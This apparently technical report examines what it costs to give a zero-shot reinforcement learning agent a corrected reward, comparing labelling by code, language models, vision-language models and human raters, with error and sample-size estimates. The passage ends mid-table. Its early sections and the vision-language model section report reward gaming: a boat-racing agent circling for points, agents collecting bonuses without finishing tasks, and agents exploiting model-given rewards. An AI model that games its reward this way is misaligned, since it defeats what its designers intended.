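# What it costs to give a zero-shot reinforcement learning agent a corrected reward

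## What a zero-shot agent is and what a reward correction changes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, typically a program that controls a robot or a simulated body, learns to act from a numerical score called the reward. Usually, engineers write the reward first and the agent trains on it, which produces a controller for that one task. A different reward requires more training. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent first trains in its environment without any task reward. When somebody later supplies one, the agent immediately returns a controller for it, with no further training or planning. Many papers call such an agent a behavioural foundation model, by analogy with large pretrained language and vision models.

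This should make errors in a reward easy to fix. Correcting an ordinary agent's reward means retraining the agent, at least in part, whereas a zero-shot agent needs only the corrected reward. But conveying that reward in a form the agent can use also takes work.

### States, policies, rewards and values

*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives the standard vocabulary. A state describes the agent's situation at one moment; for a walking robot, it might list the position and velocity of every joint. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or assigns probabilities to the possible actions. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step. Because actions have later consequences, policies are judged by the return, a long-run total in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ slightly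 below 1. With γ = 0.98, a reward 34 steps away counts for about half. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest value any policy can reach.

All of this takes the reward as given, but people get rewards wrong. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent they had trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The evident aim of the game is to finish the course ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock down the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the course, yet on average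 it scored about 20% higher than human players. The training had worked, in that the agent maximised the score, but the score was a poor proxy for what the engineers wanted. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, note more generally that rewards are hard to design at scale and that imperfect proxies can break down under optimisation. A zero-shot agent offers no protection against this, because it too returns a policy for whatever reward it receives.

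In an invented example with a smaller error, a zero-shot agent with 50 features (learned numerical descriptions of a state, explained below) controls a simulated walker, a planar body that moves along a floor. Its owner rewards only forward speed. The resulting policy gains speed by lurching, with the body pitched forward and the torso close to the ground. The owner wants to keep the reward for speed and add a penalty whenever the torso is dangerously low. The torso is that low in only 0.1% of the states in the agent's pretraining data, but it is often that low under the lurching policy.

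The set-up resembles a real benchmark. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) tested agents with 50 features on a planar walker with a state of 24 numbers and actions of six numbers each. The benchmark's reward for standing combines an upright torso with a minimum torso height, and its rewards for walking and running include a term for forward velocity. The invented owner has in effect forgotten the height term while keeping the one for velocity.

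The difference reward is the corrected reward minus the old one. For the walker, it is zero in 999 out of 1,000 pretraining states and negative in the remaining one.

### Features and ready-made policies

Suppose the agent had only two features, both with plain meanings: the forward speed in a state, and a marker equal to 1 if the torso is dangerously low and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the body could move in only three ways. The figures below are invented averages per step, with a penalty of 10 for a low torso.

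| Gait | Forward speed | Share of time torso is low | Old reward | Difference reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lurching | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Upright run | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The speed and low-torso columns give averages of what each gait does, which don't depend on the reward. A gait's score under a new reward is the sum of these averages, each multiplied by a weight. The weights are (1, 0) for the old reward and (1, −10) for the corrected one. This correction changes the highest-scoring gait from the lurch to the upright run.

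Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this bookkeeping into a method. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features,

r(s) = φ(s)·z,

where φ(s) is the list of features of state s and z is the list of weights. (Their version lets the features depend on the action and the next state as well.) The successor features of a policy, written ψ, are the features that the agent can expect to accumulate from now on if it follows that policy, with later ones discounted. The action value is then ψ(s, a)·z. The factor ψ holds everything about the body, the floor and the gait, and z holds everything about the reward, so that, as Barreto and colleagues note, a change of reward requires relearning only the part that represents the reward. The framework assumes that tasks share their dynamics and differ only in their rewards, an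 assumption that *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) spells out in its account of the method. A reward correction fits it exactly. The walker has the same legs after the correction as before.

Successor features alone only score policies that already exist. To have a good policy ready for every reward, later work let one network represent a whole family of policies, indexed by a vector z called the task embedding. The policy π_z always picks the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z)·z, where ψ(s, a, z) are the successor features of π_z itself. In training, an algorithm draws many random values of z, treats φ(s)·z as the reward for each, and improves the network on all of them together. These rewards are built from the features and carry no information about any later task. After training, choosing a value of z selects the corresponding policy from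 the network.

If r(s) = φ(s)·z for every state and training was exact, then π_z is optimal for r. Each step's features times z equal that step's reward, so the accumulated features of π_z times z equal the accumulated reward, which is the action value of π_z under r. By construction, π_z picks the action that maximises this value. It is therefore greedy with respect to its own action values, and any such policy is optimal.

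A bad choice of φ can make the agent fail, however. Touati and colleagues tried ten ways of learning φ. In a simple maze, features that amounted to the agent's coordinates described the state well but were useless for reaching goals, because no weighted sum of x and y peaks at a point in the middle of a room.

*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced forward-backward representations, which don't require choosing features separately. The method jointly trains a forward network F, which takes a state, an action and an index z, and a backward network B, which takes a possible future state. Training adjusts both until F(s, a, z)·B(s′) matches the discounted frequency with which the agent will visit s′, relative to how common s′ is in the data, if it starts with action a in state s and then follows π_z. The value of that action under any reward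 is then the sum of the reward over future states, weighted by how often the agent visits them. If the match is exact, the agent has an optimal policy for every reward, not just for weighted sums of chosen features.

Touati and colleagues point out that an exact match in a continuous space requires infinitely many features, which weakens that last promise. With 50 features, the agent has exactly optimal policies only for a 50-dimensional family of rewards, as with successor features. A correction that falls outside that family, called the feature span, reaches the agent only in part. Training may not be exact either. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) examines when exact forward-backward representations exist and shows in small demonstration problems that the training can have trouble converging.

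In practice, the result is a good approximation. Across 13 tasks in four simulated environments, Touati and colleagues found that forward-backward agents reached 81% of the score of a conventional algorithm trained on the same stored data labeled with the task's rewards. The best successor-feature method reached 74%. All four environments were deterministic, so these figures are weak evidence of how the methods perform in noisier ones.

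### From a reward to a task embedding

When a reward arrives, the agent has to find the z that stands for it. For successor features the usual method is least squares: choose the weights whose predicted rewards come closest to the actual ones,

z = argmin E[(r(s) − φ(s)·z)²] = E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ]⁻¹ E[φ(s)r(s)].

For forward-backward representations the formula is an average,

z = E[r(s)B(s)].

In both, E stands for the average over states drawn from the pretraining data. The forward-backward version multiplies each state's B-vector by its reward and averages the results. This moves z towards the B-vectors of states with high rewards and away from those of states with negative rewards.

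The two formulas are closely related. Touati and colleagues show that F contains the successor features of a particular φ, which is B multiplied by the inverse of the matrix E[BBᵀ]. With this φ, the matrices in the least-squares formula cancel, leaving E[r(s)B(s)]. Some methods also use the plain average with ordinary features. The pseudo-code in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) samples stored transitions, scores them with the environment's own reward routine, and averages features times rewards. This agrees with least squares when the features are uncorrelated and of unit size, because the matrix in the formula is then the identity.

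Both formulas need the reward's value at particular states, so whether the method is strictly zero-shot depends on how the reward is given. Touati and colleagues call the method truly zero-shot when the reward comes as an explicit function that can be evaluated at any state. When the reward comes as a set of sample states with their rewards, they call the method few-shot, although it still involves no planning. Most of their own experiments were few-shot by this definition, because the agents received each walker, cheetah and quadruped task as 10,000 reward samples. They gave the goal directly only in the maze.

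Grigsby and colleagues argue that an agent that requires a large reward-labelled dataset in advance does not fit the usual meaning of zero-shot, which in most of machine learning is doing well on a new task at the first attempt with no prior data about it. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, instead rule out fine-tuning, planning and heavy computation at test time. They propose as the strict standard that the work of extracting a policy should not grow with the number of behaviours the agent has stored. These limits apply only once the reward is available, so an agent can meet the strict standard and still need thousands of labels to specify the reward.

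It matters a great deal whether a corrected reward is given as a function or as samples. If the walker's owner can write "subtract 10 whenever torso height is below this line", the correction is an explicit function, and a program can apply it to any number of stored states. If the owner can only recognise a dangerous posture on sight, the correction consists of a few judgements about particular states.

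### The correction as a vector of its own

Both inference formulas are linear in the reward, and this has a convenient consequence. Write the corrected reward as r_new = r_old + r_diff, where r_diff is the difference reward. For a forward-backward agent,

E[r_new(s)B(s)] = E[r_old(s)B(s)] + E[r_diff(s)B(s)],

so z_new = z_old + z_diff. Least squares gives the same result, because the matrix E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ does not involve the reward and multiplies both parts alike. The identity holds exactly when all three embeddings come from the same states. If z_old and z_diff come from different samples, it holds up to sampling error, and for rewards inside the feature span least squares removes even that, provided that each sample is varied enough to pin down all the weights and the labels are free of noise.

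An owner who has kept the old embedding therefore doesn't need to embed the speed reward again. They only need to compute the embedding of "−10 if the torso is dangerously low, otherwise 0" and add it to the old one.

The embeddings of the old reward and the difference reward add up to the embedding of the corrected reward, but their policies do not combine this way. In every row of the table, the values under the old reward and the difference reward sum to the value under the corrected reward, because the value of a fixed gait is linear in the reward. The best gait, however, depends on the reward. Under the difference reward alone, standing still does as well as running upright, since both keep the torso off the floor. Blending a lurch with standing still does not produce an upright run. Running upright is a separate policy that the agent must already have learned in pretraining, and the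 sum of the two embeddings selects it.

The owner has to add the unscaled z_old and z_diff and then rescale the sum, because rescaling z_old first can change which policy is selected. Touati and colleagues rescale z to a fixed length, the square root of the number of features (about 7.1 for 50 features), before it enters the policy network. This does no harm for a single reward, because doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. But it erases the size of the old embedding, and the relative sizes of z_old and z_diff determine how large the penalty is compared with the reward for speed. Suppose that rescaling had stretched the old embedding fivefold and the owner added an unscaled z_diff to it. In the two-feature version, the sum would be (5, −10), which selects the same policy as (1, −2), so the penalty would in effect shrink from 10 to 2. Lurching would then score 3.0 − 0.4 =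 2.6 against 2.5 for the upright run, and the walker would keep lurching.

Additivity is also a property of these two formulas, not of zero-shot agents in general. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the least-squares answer and adjusts it to widen the gap between the predicted rewards of high-reward and low-reward states. Which states count as high-reward depends on the whole reward, so the embedding of a sum of rewards is no longer the sum of their embeddings. Di Ventura and colleagues describe functional reward encoding, in which a neural network reads a set of labelled states and outputs z, but is not constrained to be additive.

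### Four costs

"Cheap" can mean several things when someone corrects a reward, and the answers come apart quickly.

Human time is the time people spend thinking, writing code, watching recordings or giving judgements. Labels are the values of the reward at individual states, from any source. Human time and the number of labels rise together only if a person supplies every label. At an assumed three seconds per state, a person needs more than eight hours to supply 10,000 labels, while a short program, once written and checked, supplies the same number with no further human time. The specification cost of a corrected reward consists of human time, labels and any other information that conveys the reward.

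Environment steps are the real or simulated movements that the correction requires. Labelling stored data requires none, but *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes a case where they are necessary. If the reward is a black box, such as direct feedback from a user, nobody can attach it to old data, so the agent has to act and observe the reward it receives. The walker would have to go down into the dangerous posture to find out that it carries a penalty, which is safe in a simulator but can be harmful with a real machine.

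Computation is the smallest requirement of the two linear formulas. With 50 features and 10,000 labelled states, computing the least-squares matrix takes about 25 million multiplications, plus one pass of each state through the feature network. An ordinary laptop can do this in moments.

This report leaves out the compute used for pretraining, because pretraining is already finished and is the same whether the walker's owner supplies a new embedding or fine-tunes the policy. It is by far the largest computation involved (Touati and colleagues ran a million gradient steps for each agent). Someone still deciding between building a zero-shot agent and an ordinary one would have to count it, spread over all the rewards and corrections the agent would ever receive.

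## Who or what can label states under the corrected reward

Labelling takes almost no effort when a program can compute the correction from variables that the robot or simulator already records. The invented walker's penalty, for example, takes one line of code because each stored state includes the torso's height. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, compute reference task embeddings from 50,000 labelled states, which they describe as standard practice. A program can label that many in seconds. For the walker, about 50 of the labels would be penalties and the rest zeros.

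If the owner complained instead that the walker's movement alarms bystanders, no such line of code would exist, because no recorded variable measures alarm. The owner could penalise sudden changes of speed or a swaying torso, but these are guesses about what alarms people, and somebody has to watch the motion to check them. Even simple corrections are difficult for agents that learn from camera images, because a low torso is visible in the picture but the data contain no height for a program to read. Rupf and colleagues note that judging success from a single image is not straightforward and takes substantial resources. They add that the pretraining data may be unavailable or proprietary, in which case the owner must record some states before even a finished program has anything to label.

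Only the difference between the corrected reward and the old one needs a new labeller, because the embedding of that difference can be added to the old reward's embedding. A person or a vision model can therefore label each state by answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether the movement looks alarming. The owner decides once how large the penalty for a "yes" should be.

### Code written by people

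A hand-written reward requires access to the relevant variables and a person who understands them. It adds no random noise, since identical states always get identical labels, but the program applies any mistake in the definition consistently. Suppose the owner sets the height line so high that the torso falls below it in 30% of the steps of a normal upright run. The run then scores 2.5 − 3.0 = −0.5 per step, which is less than the 0 for standing still. Lurching also scores below 0, because the torso is low even more often, so the agent stops moving. The owner can't detect this mistake from the least-squares fit, which measures only how well the features reproduce the labels.

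Published benchmarks contain hand-written rewards that produce poor behaviour. In *RDA*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested some of them on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. One task is to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. With the benchmark's own reward, the humanoid reached the package but did not deliver it properly. The hand-written rewards also largely failed on the other three tasks tested. Some of these failures may be due to training rather than the rewards, since each policy trained for only 10 million steps.

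### Code written by language models

A language model can write the same kind of program from a description in words and a list of the available variables. The program then runs without the model, so labeling 50,000 states takes no more model calls than labeling 500.

Some of the errors are easy to catch because they stop the program. *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (2025), a paper on coordinating groups of vehicles, reports errors such as undefined variables, divisions by zero and missing brackets in a test of 600 generated reward functions. Having the model analyse the environment's code before writing the reward removed many of them.

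Code that runs but rewards the wrong thing is more dangerous. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, used the model Claude Haiku 4.5 to write bonus rewards for agents learning small grid-world puzzles, such as fetching a key to open a door. One common error, which they call reward flooding, lets the agent collect bonuses without finishing the task. Another is code that treats a variable as if it meant something else. On a puzzle that involves crossing a gap in lava, the success rate fell from 64.4% without a bonus to 38.2% with a bonus written in one attempt. The same prompt could also produce very different rewards. On one of the key-and-door puzzles, the standard deviation of the success rate was 47.5 percentage points across generated rewards, compared with 0.3 across training runs.

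Wang and colleagues then sent the model its previous code, the results of a short training run and warnings about typical errors. This raised success on a puzzle called KeyCorridor from 31.2% to 86.7%. Much of the gain may come from the warnings alone. When the first prompt already contained them, along with a full description of the variables, the extra rounds gave no statistically reliable benefit in any of six comparisons across three models and two puzzles. This suggests that an owner's effort is better spent on describing the variables exactly before asking for any code.

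A model has fewer chances to make a mistake when writing a single penalty than when writing the reward for a whole task, but misreading one variable can still make the penalty useless. If the model assumes centimetres where the simulator records metres, every torso height counts as dangerously low and every state receives −10. All three gaits then lose 10 points per step, so their order stays the same and the walker keeps lurching.

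Some systems, such as Eureka (2023), automate the search for better reward code. Eureka has a language model propose several rewards, trains a policy on each, keeps the best and has the model improve it. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) observes that Eureka cannot define by itself what good performance is. When Lee, Subramanian and colleagues tested Eureka on a task where a humanoid was meant to push a package gently, the humanoid threw the package, which passed the success check but did not follow the instruction. Their own system adds a model that watches videos of the resulting behaviour, and its humanoid pushed the package as instructed. Another language model, GPT-4.1, graded how well the behaviour matched the instructions, so these grades can also contain labelling errors.

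For each humanoid task, their system tried eight rewards in each of five rounds and trained a policy on every one. A zero-shot agent could return those 40 policies without further training, so it is practical for its owner to check a corrected reward by watching how the agent behaves, whoever wrote the code.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes text and images or video, and answers in text. To label states with one, the owner must supply recordings and a written question. The owner doesn't need code that measures the relevant quantity, so this approach also suits corrections such as the one about alarming movement.

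*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurate such labels are. The researchers gave 22 models 2,831 videos of real robots, each with its task instruction, and asked for a progress score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). People had verified all the reference scores. The models' average errors ranged from 0.665 to 1.607 points. The most accurate was an 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained for this purpose, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691 and GPT-5 at 0.811. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one group of videos and 1.366 on another. These general-purpose models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but when accuracy varies this much between robots and scenes, a benchmark average is a poor guide to accuracy on any particular robot.

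They also tested how the errors affect behaviour by fine-tuning a robot arm's policy with rewards from different labellers. Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before fine-tuning) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| Specially trained model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

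With so few trials, the gap between the person and the specially trained model is uncertain, but the arm clearly learned much less from Gemini's rewards. Nobody computed a task embedding in this experiment, so the results are only indirect evidence of how a zero-shot agent would perform with such labels.

The models also scored whole episodes, whereas the inference formulas need a reward for each state. A model could score single images instead, but a still image does not show speed. Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLZero*, therefore use short stacks of consecutive frames when they match an image to a recorded state. For the walker, a model could judge the height of the torso from one frame, but would need several to judge a lurch. Sikchi and colleagues also warn that agents can exploit rewards from vision-language models by finding behaviour that the model scores highly but a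 person would not.

False positives are a common labelling error. *VLAW* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, reports that a vision-language model answered "yes" too often when asked directly whether a robot had succeeded. Accepting a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced false positives in a check against 40 hand-labelled recordings.

False positives matter a great deal for a correction like the walker's. A model that wrongly flags 1% of safe postures would produce about 500 false alarms in 50,000 states, and at most 50 correct ones. If the false alarms are random, they act roughly like a small constant penalty and do little harm beyond adding noise. But if they are all for one harmless posture, perhaps a raised leg that hides the torso, the agent learns to avoid that posture.

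Models can also give poor labels when asked which of two images is better. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), small models compared images of simulated robot tasks. Their accuracy was above the chance level of 49.5% on most tasks, but close to it on the tasks of opening a drawer and a door.

### Reward models fitted to a few labels

Another option is to have people label a few hundred states and fit a reward model, a function that predicts the labels of all the others. Qu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Reward Inference on Graph*, do this by linking each recorded state and action to similar ones. A prediction is a weighted average of the rewards at the linked points, and training sets the weights so that the labelled points predict one another well. With R_L for the known labels, the predictions for all the unlabelled points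 are

R_U = (I − W_UU)⁻¹ W_UL R_L,

where W_UL holds the weights from unlabelled to labelled points and W_UU the weights among the unlabelled ones.

The method depends on learning which variables matter. On a walking task for the simulated walker, policies trained on the predicted rewards reached a return of 950 when the method weighed each part of the state and action separately, but only 262 when it combined them into one state distance and one action distance. Errors fell as the share of labelled data rose and tended to be larger for bodies with more joints. All the labels were true rewards from the simulator, so labels from people would probably give larger errors.

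Such a model typically errs by smoothing over sharp boundaries. It predicts similar rewards for similar states, whereas the walker's penalty jumps from 0 to −10 at a particular height. If none of the labelled states has a low torso, every entry of R_L in the formula is zero for the difference reward, so every prediction is zero and the correction has no effect.

A zero-shot agent already has a simple reward model, the weighted sum of its features that least squares fits to the labels. If that model is fitted to 500 labels and then used to label 50,000 states, running least squares on the new labels returns the same z as the original 500. A separate reward model can help only if it uses something else, such as the raw joint positions or a different notion of similarity. Even then, the agent can use only the part of the model's predictions that lies in the span of its features.

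### People: ratings or comparisons

People can label states even when nobody can write the correction down, and human labels produced the best results in the robot-arm experiment. The people labeling need recordings to look at, a clear question and time. They can give each state a number (a rating) or choose the better of two states (a comparison).

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested both formats on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They used seven tasks, five of which had known correct answers, and for each task they randomly assigned 100 workers to one format or the other. To compare the error rates, they converted the ratings into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. The times in the table are medians for the whole set of questions, and the last column is the rating time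 divided by the number of items.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, rating | Time, comparing | Time, rating | Rating time per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of 25 circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s | 7 s |
| Spelling mistakes in 8 paragraphs | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s | 66 s |
| Ages in 10 photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s | 7 s |
| Distances between 16 pairs of cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s | 19 s |
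| Pitch of 10 piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s | 13 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate every time, but a comparison yields at most one bit of information, while a rating on a scale with 100 values can yield up to 6.6 bits if the rater is perfectly accurate. Shah and colleagues therefore also estimated the underlying quantities from the answers of five workers per format. Comparisons reduced the squared error for city distances from 0.330 to 0.168. For piano notes the gain was small relative to the variation between repetitions, and for spelling mistakes ratings were slightly better. In their theory, the error shrinks at the same rate in both formats as the number of answers grows, so the better format depends on how noisy each kind of answer is. They recommend trying both on a few items with known answers.

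Other measurements show a smaller speed advantage for comparing, or none. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) is the closest to judging a robot's movement, since its participants judged computer-generated gestures. They finished each page about 6 seconds faster when comparing than when rating. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants took about 10 seconds to read and rate a caption. Comparing was not clearly faster, because it required reading two captions, but their comparisons agreed with one another better than their ratings did. *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) found that star ratings and comparisons were both quick per question, while choosing numbers on a free scale took much longer.

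Even if each comparison takes less effort than a rating, comparisons can take more effort overall because more of them are needed. Comparing every pair among 500 states takes 124,750 answers. Choosing each pair based on earlier answers reduces the number needed for a full ranking to the order of N log N, or roughly 4,500, which is still nine times as many as 500 ratings. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that comparing two poor candidates reveals little about the best ones, but that comparisons are very effective for ordering the top contenders once these are known. Combining ratings and comparisons may work better than using either alone. In one simple setting, *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) found that spending a fixed budget on both gave more accurate scores than spending it all on one.

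The way ratings are wrong also matters for a reward correction. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, study a rater whose average rating is the square of the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Squaring keeps the order of the rewards but exaggerates the differences near the top. They prove better guarantees for comparisons than for ratings when the ratings have an extreme bias of this kind, but find no provable advantage when comparisons are as biased and noisy as the ratings.

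Ji and colleagues consider single decisions, where a rating that preserves the order of the options still identifies the best one. A walker's rewards add up over many steps, so the same bias can change which gait scores higher. Suppose one gait earns a true reward of 0.5 at every step, while another alternates between 0.9 and 0. The steady gait is better, averaging 0.5 against 0.45. If the ratings are the squares of the true rewards, the steady gait averages 0.25 and the uneven one 0.405, so an agent trained on these ratings prefers the worse gait.

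Comparisons avoid this distortion but do not determine the exact size of a penalty. If the walker's owner prefers the upright run to the lurch, the penalty p must satisfy 2.5 > 3.0 − 0.2p, so p must be greater than 2.5, but it could be 3 or 10. The inference formulas also need a number for each state, so comparisons require a further step to yield a task embedding.

### From labels to hours

None of these experiments timed people labelling a robot's states. In the closest measurements, Shah and colleagues' workers took 7 seconds to judge a circle or a photograph and 10 seconds for a caption. A yes-or-no question about a posture should be somewhat quicker, and 5 seconds is a reasonable assumption.

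| Number of labels | At 5 s (assumed) | At 7 s (circles, photographs) | At 10 s (captions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 42 minutes | 58 minutes | 1.4 hours |
| 10,000 | 13.9 hours | 19.4 hours | 27.8 hours |
| 50,000 | 69 hours | 97 hours | 139 hours |

These hours assume that one person works without interruption and gives one answer per state. If five people label each state to reduce noise, the work takes five times as many hours. Judging movement takes longer than judging posture because a 10-second clip takes 10 seconds to watch at normal speed.

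An automatic labeller still takes some human time, because somebody should check its work. Checking 200 labels at 7 seconds each takes about 23 minutes. For the walker, a random sample of that size would usually contain no penalised states, so the owner should draw half the sample from states the labeller marked as dangerous. That would probably reveal any wrongly penalised postures. Missed dangers are harder to find among the 49,950 states labelled zero. The best places to look are just above the height line and in recordings of the lurch that prompted the correction.

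## How many labelled states the agent needs

Published experiments with zero-shot agents have used between 32 and 400,000 labelled states per reward. The simulator's code usually supplied the labels, so the researchers had little reason to use fewer.

The number of labelled states a correction needs depends on the inference formula, the noise in the labels, the number of features and how much of the correction lies in the span of the features. The calculations below assume that the owner draws states at random from the pretraining data.

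### Fitting the labels by least squares

The easiest case is a correction that lies in the feature span and has exact labels. The difference reward is then φ(s)·w for some list of 50 weights w, and each labelled state gives one linear equation in those 50 unknowns. Labels for 50 states with linearly independent features therefore determine the weights. Touati and colleagues found that the forward-backward features in their walker varied in all 50 dimensions, so at least 50 labels were needed. It would be safer to collect perhaps 100, because among exactly 50 random states some combination of features usually hardly varies, and a tiny labelling error can then cause a large error in the weights.

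Labels from people are noisy. Suppose the owner wants to penalise movement that alarms bystanders, and people rate how alarming each state looks from 1 to 10. Their ratings scatter around the right value with variance s². By a standard result of regression theory, the estimated weights ŵ scatter around the right ones with covariance (s²/n)Σ⁻¹, where n is the number of labels and Σ = E[φφᵀ]. The mean squared error of the predicted reward is therefore

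E[(φ·ŵ − φ·w)²] ≈ trace(Σ · (s²/n)Σ⁻¹) = 50·s²/n.

If a single rating is typically off by one point, the predicted reward is typically off by 0.32 points with 500 ratings and by 0.1 with 5,000. At 7 seconds per rating, 500 ratings take about an hour and 5,000 take almost ten. These error estimates use the approximation 50·s²/n for the mean squared error, where s is the typical error of one rating and n is the number of ratings. The approximation is good only when n is many times 50. For normally distributed features the exact expression is 50·s²/(n − 51), so with 100 ratings the mean squared error is about twice what the approximation gives.

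Part of a correction may also lie outside the feature span. The difference reward is then φ·w + u, where u is the part that no weighted sum of features can reproduce. Adding labels does not recover u. In a finite sample, u also distorts the estimated weights, much as label noise does, and adds roughly 50·E[u²]/n to the error.

This affects how to allocate a fixed number of ratings. Five people could each rate the same 500 states, or they could rate 2,500 different states between them. Both plans reduce the random noise in the ratings equally, but only the second also reduces the disturbance from u. Rating new states is therefore better unless the owner wants to check how far the raters agree.

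Neighbouring frames of a video do not count as separate random states. A humanoid controller running at 50 steps per second produces 500 states in ten seconds, but if the robot is walking steadily, most of them are near copies of one another. The agent learns much less about the reward from labels for these 500 states than from labels for 500 states taken from different recordings.

### Averaging needs more labels

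Forward-backward agents usually compute the task embedding with the average z = E[r(s)B(s)], which has sampling error even when every label is correct. A random sample contains slightly too many of some states and too few of others, which shifts the average towards the B-vectors of the over-represented states. Least squares corrects for this because the matrix in its formula is computed from the features in the sample.

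The size of the error is easy to estimate. The calculation that follows is this report's own, not a published result. It assumes that the 50 components of B are uncorrelated and have a mean square of 1, so that E[BBᵀ] is the identity matrix, and that every B-vector has a squared length of exactly 50. The networks that Touati and colleagues trained meet the second condition by construction, and an extra term in the training objective pushes them towards the first. Suppose also that the reward lies in the feature span and has a mean square of 1. Then r = B·z, and z has length 1. Each labelled state contributes the vector rB to the average, and the mean squared distance of these contributions from z is

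E[|rB − z|²] = E[r²|B|²] − |z|² = 50 − 1 = 49.

Averaging n independent contributions divides their variance by n, so the relative error of z is about √(49/n), which is 7% with 10,000 labels and 31% with 500. Under these assumptions, the reward that the agent ends up maximising has the same relative error.

If only a share q of the reward's mean square lies in the span, the 49 becomes 50/q − 1. The table gives the resulting errors, with a column for agents with 256 features, such as the humanoid models described below.

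| Labelled states | 50 features, reward fully in span | 50 features, 10% in span | 256 features, reward fully in span |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 31% | 100% | 71% |
| 5,120 | 10% | 31% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 22% | 16% |
| 50,000 | 3% | 10% | 7% |
| 100,000 | 2% | 7% | 5% |
| 400,000 | 1% | 4% | 3% |

For a correction inside the span, the owner's most important decision is which formula to use. Averaging takes 4,900 exact labels to reduce the error to 10%, or nine and a half hours at 7 seconds per label. Least squares recovers the embedding from the 100 labels suggested above, which take about 12 minutes. This advantage shrinks quickly as more of the correction falls outside the span. With half of the correction's mean square outside, reducing the error in the representable part to 10% takes about 5,000 labels by least squares and 9,900 by averaging. With 90% outside, it takes about 45,000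 and 49,900.

The owner of a forward-backward agent can use least squares too, by fitting weights w so that B(s)·w matches the labels and then computing z = E[BBᵀ]w. Computing the matrix E[BBᵀ] requires no labels, so the owner can average BBᵀ over any number of stored states. If the pretraining data are unavailable, w alone is a reasonable substitute for z, because training has pushed the matrix towards the identity. Least squares is also safer when the owner has to record fresh states, because it still finds the right weights for a reward in the span of B's features if those states are distributed differently from the pretraining data. The plain average is wrong in that case, however many states the owner records.

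Averaging does better than least squares when labels are both few and noisy. With fewer than 50 labels, the least-squares problem has no unique solution unless the owner adds a constraint. If the noise is as large as the reward, the two methods perform equally well at roughly 100 labels.

An owner who averages the contributions rB should first subtract the mean from the labels. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in a task that never ends, but it makes the contributions longer, which increases the sampling error. With 10,000 labels, ratings that average 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1 give an error of about 40%, measured against the part of the ratings that varies. Subtracting 5.5 from every rating reduces the error to about 7%.

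An agent with a wrong embedding can still choose the better gait. It ranks two gaits by the dot product of z with the difference between their average B-vectors. Each average has a length of at most √50, so the difference has a length of at most 14.1. If the reward is scaled to a mean square of 1 and its size is roughly unrelated to the features, the sampling error in this dot product has a standard deviation of at most 14.1/√n with n labels. That is 0.63 with 500 labels and 0.14 with 10,000. If the better gait leads by 1 per step, 500 labels would put the two gaits in the right order at least about 94% of the time. A trained agent chooses among many more than two gaits, so its error rate could be higher.

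### What published experiments used

Touati and colleagues took their figure of 10,000 labels per task from an earlier method called APS. Offline TD3, the conventional algorithm used for the 81% average quoted earlier, received 500 times as many labels, because every one of the 5 million transitions stored for the walker, cheetah or quadruped had a reward.

They repeated the experiment on three stored datasets, each collected by a different exploration method. On the best dataset, RND, the forward-backward agent reached 85% of the conventional score. The table shows some of the agent's raw scores, each obtained with 10,000 labels and averaged over ten training runs.

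| Task | APS data | Proto data | RND data |
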